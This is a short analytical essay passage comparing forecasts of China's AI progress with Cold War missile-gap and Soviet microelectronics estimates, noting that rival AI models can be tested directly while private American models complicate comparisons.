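Forecasts of Chinese AI models have erred in the same order as those behind the missile gap, first too high and then too low. Estimators predicted far too many Soviet missiles in 1957 and far too few in 1964. Schmidt overestimated China and then, seven years later, underestimated it. Each time, forecasters seem to have extrapolated from the latest surprise. Schmidt made his first forecast just after China released its 2017 plan, and others put China years behind just after ChatGPT came out.

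Soviet microelectronics is the closest precedent for Chinese labs' distillation of American models. The CIA estimated that Western help had cut the Soviet lag in chips by ten years, but nobody can observe how far behind the Soviets would have been without that help. Claims about how far behind China would be without American models have the same weakness.

Outsiders can test a rival's AI models directly, which is the main difference from judging a rival's economy. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but Americans had no such way to test the Soviet economy. Errors about Chinese models therefore come to light within months. American models are now harder to assess because companies keep some of their best ones private. Whenever they do, comparing public models understates China's lag, and forecasters in Beijing have to estimate the difference.
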